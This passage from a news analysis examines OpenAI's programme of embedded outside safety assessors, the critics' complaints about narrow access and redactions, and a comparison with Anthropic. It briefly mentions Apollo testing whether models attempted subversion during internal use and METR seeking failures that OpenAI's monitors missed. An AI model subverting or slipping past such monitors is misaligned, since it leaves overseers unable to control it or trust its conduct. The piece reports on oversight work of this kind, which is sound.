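OpenAI wrote that the programme supports its commitments under the White House accord, "where we agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. ITPro interprets this as an admission that political pressure forced OpenAI to act, but OpenAI only linked the programme to the accord.

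The accord is easier to satisfy because it does not promise employee-like access. The METR and Apollo work could reasonably count as independent assessment of some safety controls, but it is less clear that four studies on separate subjects amount to an external audit of the company's controls as a whole.

### The dispute over the programme

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed really able to talk to employees. She argued that employees "help you find your blind spots". An outsider may not know that a test failed or that a team raised a concern, and so would not know to ask for the records. The assessors also lack access to Slack, so they can't find these discussions on their own.

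Tomek Korbak, another of the dismissed researchers, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Balesni said that during his last week at the company he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and that he had asked colleagues why they had to do this after Altman's public promise.

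Korbak and Balesni's accounts are useful because both had direct experience of OpenAI's work with outsiders, though they also had reason to be angry with the company. Their main point can be accepted without trusting their accounts, because the published terms contain the same limits.

thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo will test whether models have attempted subversion during internal use, and METR will look for failures that OpenAI's monitors missed. Neither task is the same as checking, for example, whether OpenAI followed its rule to halt development when Astra reached the Critical level. OpenAI's own September plan had included checking whether staff followed the conditions in a safety case, so this omission is hard to explain.

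Most of the critics see some value in the programme. thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that no law forced OpenAI to admit them. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who works on AI policy, called the METR assessment extremely narrow but considered the collaborations a reasonable first step towards broader access.

OpenAI replied that no standard yet exists for embedded evaluations. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said the company expected "to deepen these relationships over time" and to share what it learned. OpenAI said assessors could ask to speak to employees who were not on the approved list and ask the company to confirm things they had heard informally. Ahmad said on X that OpenAI was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

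OpenAI is right that the field is still working out its rules. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard on minimum operating conditions, which Transluce will use to document its terms, but governments have only begun to write their own. In September, California's governor signed two laws, one setting standards for organisations that employ evaluators and one creating a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to require embedded evaluators at the most powerful developers, Jefferson Public Radio reports.

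However, the lack of a standard is a weak answer to the complaint about Altman's pledge. He chose the words "employee-like access", and OpenAI did not need an industry standard to let an assessor read more internal messages. The lack of a standard better explains why the four agreements differ, since each assessor had to negotiate its own terms.

OpenAI has a stronger reason for limiting access. AI companies worry that evaluators could take confidential information to rivals, according to CNA. Many people in this small field move between laboratories, and an assessor who read all of OpenAI's research plans could be working for a competitor a few months later. The conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in OpenAI's protocols reduce this risk and might allow the company to give assessors broader access in future.

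Confidentiality is also the main argument for redactions, because a report that explained exactly how to get past OpenAI's monitors could help someone do it. *Question mark over AI giants’ audits*, an opinion column in Financial Express, accepts this but proposes that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold. Under Transluce's terms, OpenAI can request redactions, and disputes go to OpenAI's own staff and executives or to its foundation's board committee. The committee is meant to be independent but is still part of the organisation under review.

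### What Anthropic had delivered

OpenAI appears to have acted on the September promise before Anthropic. 24-ore's *OpenAI vendos gjashtë vlerësues të Apollo Research brenda kompanisë*, an Albanian summary of TechCrunch's reporting, credits Anthropic with the idea but says OpenAI was apparently the first company to put it into practice. Anthropic does not appear to have announced comparable agreements by early December.

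This makes it hard to tell whether OpenAI's terms are unusually restrictive. The Financial Express column notes that Amodei has argued that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. OpenAI has also called for editorial independence, but its agreements let it request the removal of evidence behind an assessor's conclusions. Anthropic would face the same pressure to protect its secrets, so its terms would be better evidence than Amodei's essay.

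Anthropic has given outsiders some access. Outside evaluators recently drew attention to its use of AI to speed up the development of new models, according to Boise State Public Radio. But OpenAI deserves credit for being the first to sign and publicly describe agreements for outsiders to work inside the company.

### What to expect from the first reports

None of the four assessors appears to have published results from the new programme by early December. Transluce was just due to begin, so its six weeks would end in mid-January at the earliest. Apollo has not announced a start date, but even if it had begun on the day of the announcement, it would not finish until mid-March 2027.

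OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. OpenAI plans to give Transluce access to more models and tests, and to information on how test results affect its release decisions. The two organisations had not finalised the details when they announced the pilot.
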